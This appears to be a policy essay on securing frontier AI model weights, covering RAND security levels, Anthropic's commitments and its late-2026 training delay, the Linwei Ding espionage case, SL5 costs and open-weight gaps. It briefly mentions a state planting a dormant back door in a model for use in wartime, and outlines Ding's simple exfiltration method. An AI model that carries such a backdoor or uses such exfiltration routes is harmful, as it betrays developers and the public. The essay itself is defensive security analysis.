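No AI developer has reached SL5, and none is likely to before 2028. The best-informed public estimate, from May 2025, put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic's firm commitments still don't cover attacks by a state that specifically targets the company. There is no credible estimate of what SL5 would cost a developer. Losses from slower research may well exceed the cost of the buildings, and a developer would bear both while receiving only part of the benefit.

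### Anthropic's promises

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises, on its own, to keep protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 combines filters against misuse with security controls meant to stop people from stealing the weights.

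As Anthropic defined it in 2025, ASL-3 covered criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and broad state campaigns against many targets at once. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically with new methods, or "sophisticated insiders" with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. ASL-3 is therefore roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3, but with weaker protection against insiders.

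The insider exclusion matters more because Anthropic runs its models on other companies' clouds. Critics asked whether the head of such a company would count as an insider with authorized access, so that the standard would not cover that person copying the weights. Someone at Anthropic replied that the standard does cover a partner's employees who have physical access to the machines but no permission to read the weights, and that the company could still consider an attack outside the standard's scope a security incident.

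Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that until February 2026 Anthropic was committed to SL4 protection for more capable models, and that it now only recommends this protection to the industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, though it did not lower any protection already in place. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company won't keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

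Even the security level Anthropic recommends looks too low for its purpose. For AI that can replace a company's whole research staff, Anthropic wants developers to argue convincingly that not even teams backed by top-tier states could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". But SL4 isn't meant to stop the few operations that leading states care about most. A model that automates AI research, the SL5 draft's main use case, would very likely be the target of such an operation.

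Anthropic's separate plan for the strongest attackers is to fund "moonshot" research into unconventional security. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had chosen and begun two such projects by April 2, 2026. It also plans to log all critical development work in one place and have AI search the logs for threats, including those from its own staff. The company grades its own progress on these goals and can change them.

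### Anthropic's practice and outside checks

Most public information about Anthropic's current security comes from the company itself. In November 2026 it disclosed that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It had also replaced some outside software with its own and set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. Dozens of technical staff had moved to security, alignment and monitoring, and well over 100 more were to follow.

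The restricted environments and the smaller amount of outside software are steps toward the Weight Enclave in the SL5 draft. The 18,000 fixes are harder to interpret because outsiders don't know how serious the flaws were or how many remain. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing includes nation-states, employees under pressure and applicants with false identities among those who might take its data.

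Outside checks are weaker. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the procedures in its policy, but not whether those procedures keep the weights safe. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months, but it will largely be "grading its own homework", in Williams and Freund's words, because its policy requires an outside review in only two cases. One is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review, which may stay private. The other is when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it.

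Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, may provide a better check. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them. If their remit includes security, they could find out whether the controls on the weights work as the company describes. They would also become insiders, so the company would have to vet them.

### What the other developers had promised

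The other large developers had made weaker or vaguer promises in 2025. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 would stop opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's framework did not commit it to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

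In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to prevent theft of models in its most dangerous category as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording allows Meta to choose weaker protection if stronger protection would cost too much. In August 2025, xAI set itself the standard of preventing theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which does not cover theft by states.

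Companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 texts are a poor guide to practice in late 2026. A developer can also be more secure than it promises to be. Google, for example, has one of the most respected security teams in the industry, so its modest written commitment for dangerous models is weak evidence of how hard its systems are to break into.

### Estimates on RAND's scale

Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some developers were much further behind. She based this personal estimate on her contact with the companies, not on an inspection. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops and other hardware, although she expected companies to phase this out. A company that allows this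 fails the most basic part of TS/SCI-equivalent protection, which is knowing where the copies are.

The Gladstone AI report of April 2025 was harsher. Arnold quotes its description of the leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Gladstone had unusual inside access, but it set out to find weaknesses and so was bound to find some, and it didn't compare the laboratories with other technology companies.

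Both estimates are more than a year and a half old. Since then, Anthropic, at least, has moved many people to security, and attackers have gained AI models that find software flaws much faster than before. RAND's scale has no official assessor, so nobody can say with authority whether a given developer is now at SL3 or SL4.

There is much more agreement about SL5, the top of the scale. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, claims SL5 isn't currently possible. Nevo judged in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. The SL5 Task Force also says the industry's current best practices fall short of SL5.

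### Linwei Ding and two leaked models

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved trade secrets, not weights. In 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the chips and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work. He was meanwhile involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded.

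Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 over more than 500 files and later added charges. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The case is useful because the method was simple. An air-gapped network would have blocked the upload, and a door that checked a fingerprint as well as a badge would have exposed the colleague's trick. A limit on outbound data sized to protect weights would not have stopped the upload, because 500 documents are far smaller than model weights.

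The two known leaks of weights that RAND counted in its 2024 study also happened without a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its 2023 language model to outside researchers, and someone posted it online within about a week. In 2024, an employee of an early Mistral customer leaked a compressed copy of a model that the customer had received. Better security at the developers' own data centers could not have prevented either leak, because the leaked copies were already held elsewhere.

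Like the known breaches of government secrets, these cases don't show how often states succeed. Better reporting would help a little, although companies can report only the thefts they detect. Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law (Anthropic, 2026) lists the unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights among "critical safety incidents".

### The timetable and the price

Thiergart and colleagues want American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The date may have slipped slightly, since in May 2025 Thiergart was aiming for SL5 within three years and thought the work needed to happen in one or two.

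SL5 may not be ready in time for the danger it is meant to address. The March 2026 draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. If SL5 became possible only at the end of 2029 and took another six months to activate, it would be in place in mid-2030, perhaps two years too late. If everything were ready in early 2028, SL5 could be running that summer.

In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, Nevo recommends a national program lasting two to three years. The government would first study which existing sites it could convert, then build small prototypes that can run models but not train them. A prototype could house a model found after training to be too dangerous to leave on ordinary servers. Finally, the government would build full-scale data centers, which it would own and private partners would help operate, as at the national laboratories.

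| Item | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale SL5 data centers | Tens of billions of dollars | How much of this is for security |
| National program | Two to three years | The price of the whole program |
| SL5 available to developers | 2028 or 2029 | The cost to each developer |
| Switching SL5 on | Within six months | Research lost during the change |

A developer would have to buy a data center anyway, so the total of tens of billions doesn't show how much security adds. On a $30 billion campus, SL5 would cost $600 million if it added 2 percent and $6 billion if it added 20 percent. No credible estimate narrows that range, because nobody has built such a site and the draft standard leaves expensive choices open, such as whether to shield racks or rooms.

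How much research would slow is even less certain, and the loss would recur every year. A developer whose researchers work 10 percent more slowly loses about five weeks of progress a year. At 30 percent it loses nearly four months, which could be its whole lead over a rival. Thiergart thinks compartments as strict as the government's would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity, and that few frontier engineers would agree to live beside a data center in the desert. Those judgments are reasonable, but they aren't based on measurements. A developer could measure the slowdown by having one team work under the SL5 rules for a few months and comparing its output with that of similar teams.

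### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a theft would cost a developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and a $2 billion security measure would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The measure would save the developer an expected $1 billion, so a company thinking only of its profits wouldn't buy it, even though it would save society as a whole an expected $10 billion, five times what it costs.

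In one case Nevo describes, the developer could bear almost none of the harm. A foreign state might plant a back door in a model and leave it unused until a war, which would not hurt the developer's peacetime profits.

Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that slows down for security may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a thief can still steal the rival's weights. Moderate security at every developer protects the public much better than perfect security at one. Suppose three developers have similar models and each has a 30 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is about 66 percent. Making one developer perfectly secure lowers that only to 51 percent, while cutting the risk at all three to 5 percent lowers it to 14 percent.

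Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to reach SL4 alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The argument has merit, but it is also convenient, since every developer can use it to justify waiting for the others. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies described the same problem and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

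Amodei thinks competition can also push standards up. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices recruits can see, but it should work less well for security, because developers hide the details to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap for that reason. Ratings from a trusted inspector would show how developers differ without revealing how their defenses work.

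Governments could also pay developers for some of the public benefit of better security. Thiergart suggests giving developers cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a certain security level. Since frontier developers are short of power and in a hurry to build, these rewards might persuade them more easily than a subsidy for locks and shielding.

### The training delay of November 2026

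On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The start moved by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the delay was mainly to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

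Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead that size.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. This is good news for anyone who wants more security, since it suggests that a developer can hold back one large training run for six weeks and lose far less than six weeks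 of progress.

Some doubt that the delay cost Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products. But the author accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors saw no cost, because index funds had to buy the stock the same day.

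A six-week delay is long enough to fix software, move staff and restrict access to a cluster, but not to build a Red Zone or redesign a chip. The delay is best seen as a step from roughly SL3 toward SL4. It is still the clearest public case of a frontier developer giving up training time mainly to protect weights and improve alignment.

### If similar models are free within months

The strongest economic objection to protecting weights this heavily is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, will soon catch up. The UK AI Security Institute found that these models trail the frontier by only a few months on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. The US government estimates that the overall gap is six to eight months. A developer might therefore spend billions and slow its own research to protect its weights from a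 foreign state that could soon download a comparable model for free.

That gap, however, is between public models. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If open models were six to eight months behind at release, someone who stole Mythos in February would have been 10 to 12 months ahead of any downloadable model. The gap also depends partly on copying through distillation, which Amodei says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but they can't distill a model that no outsider can query.

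Thiergart argues instead that security would matter even if China had caught up. Two countries that were level in a race to automate AI research would have strong reasons to sabotage each other, and a developer that lost a few weeks at the wrong moment might never recover. This is a good argument for security, but it supports spending on different measures. Defending against sabotage means inspecting chips, screening training data and checking that nobody has altered the weights, while radio shielding and limits on outbound data mostly prevent theft.

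Governments could also weaken the objection by preventing the most dangerous models from becoming freely available. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, whether or not their weights are open. Critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. A developer in a country without such a law could also still publish its weights.

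The objection to SL5 is therefore strong for a model that has been on sale for months. It is much weaker for one that a developer keeps in-house to do research, because in that case the gap between the model a thief could steal and the models anyone can download may grow.
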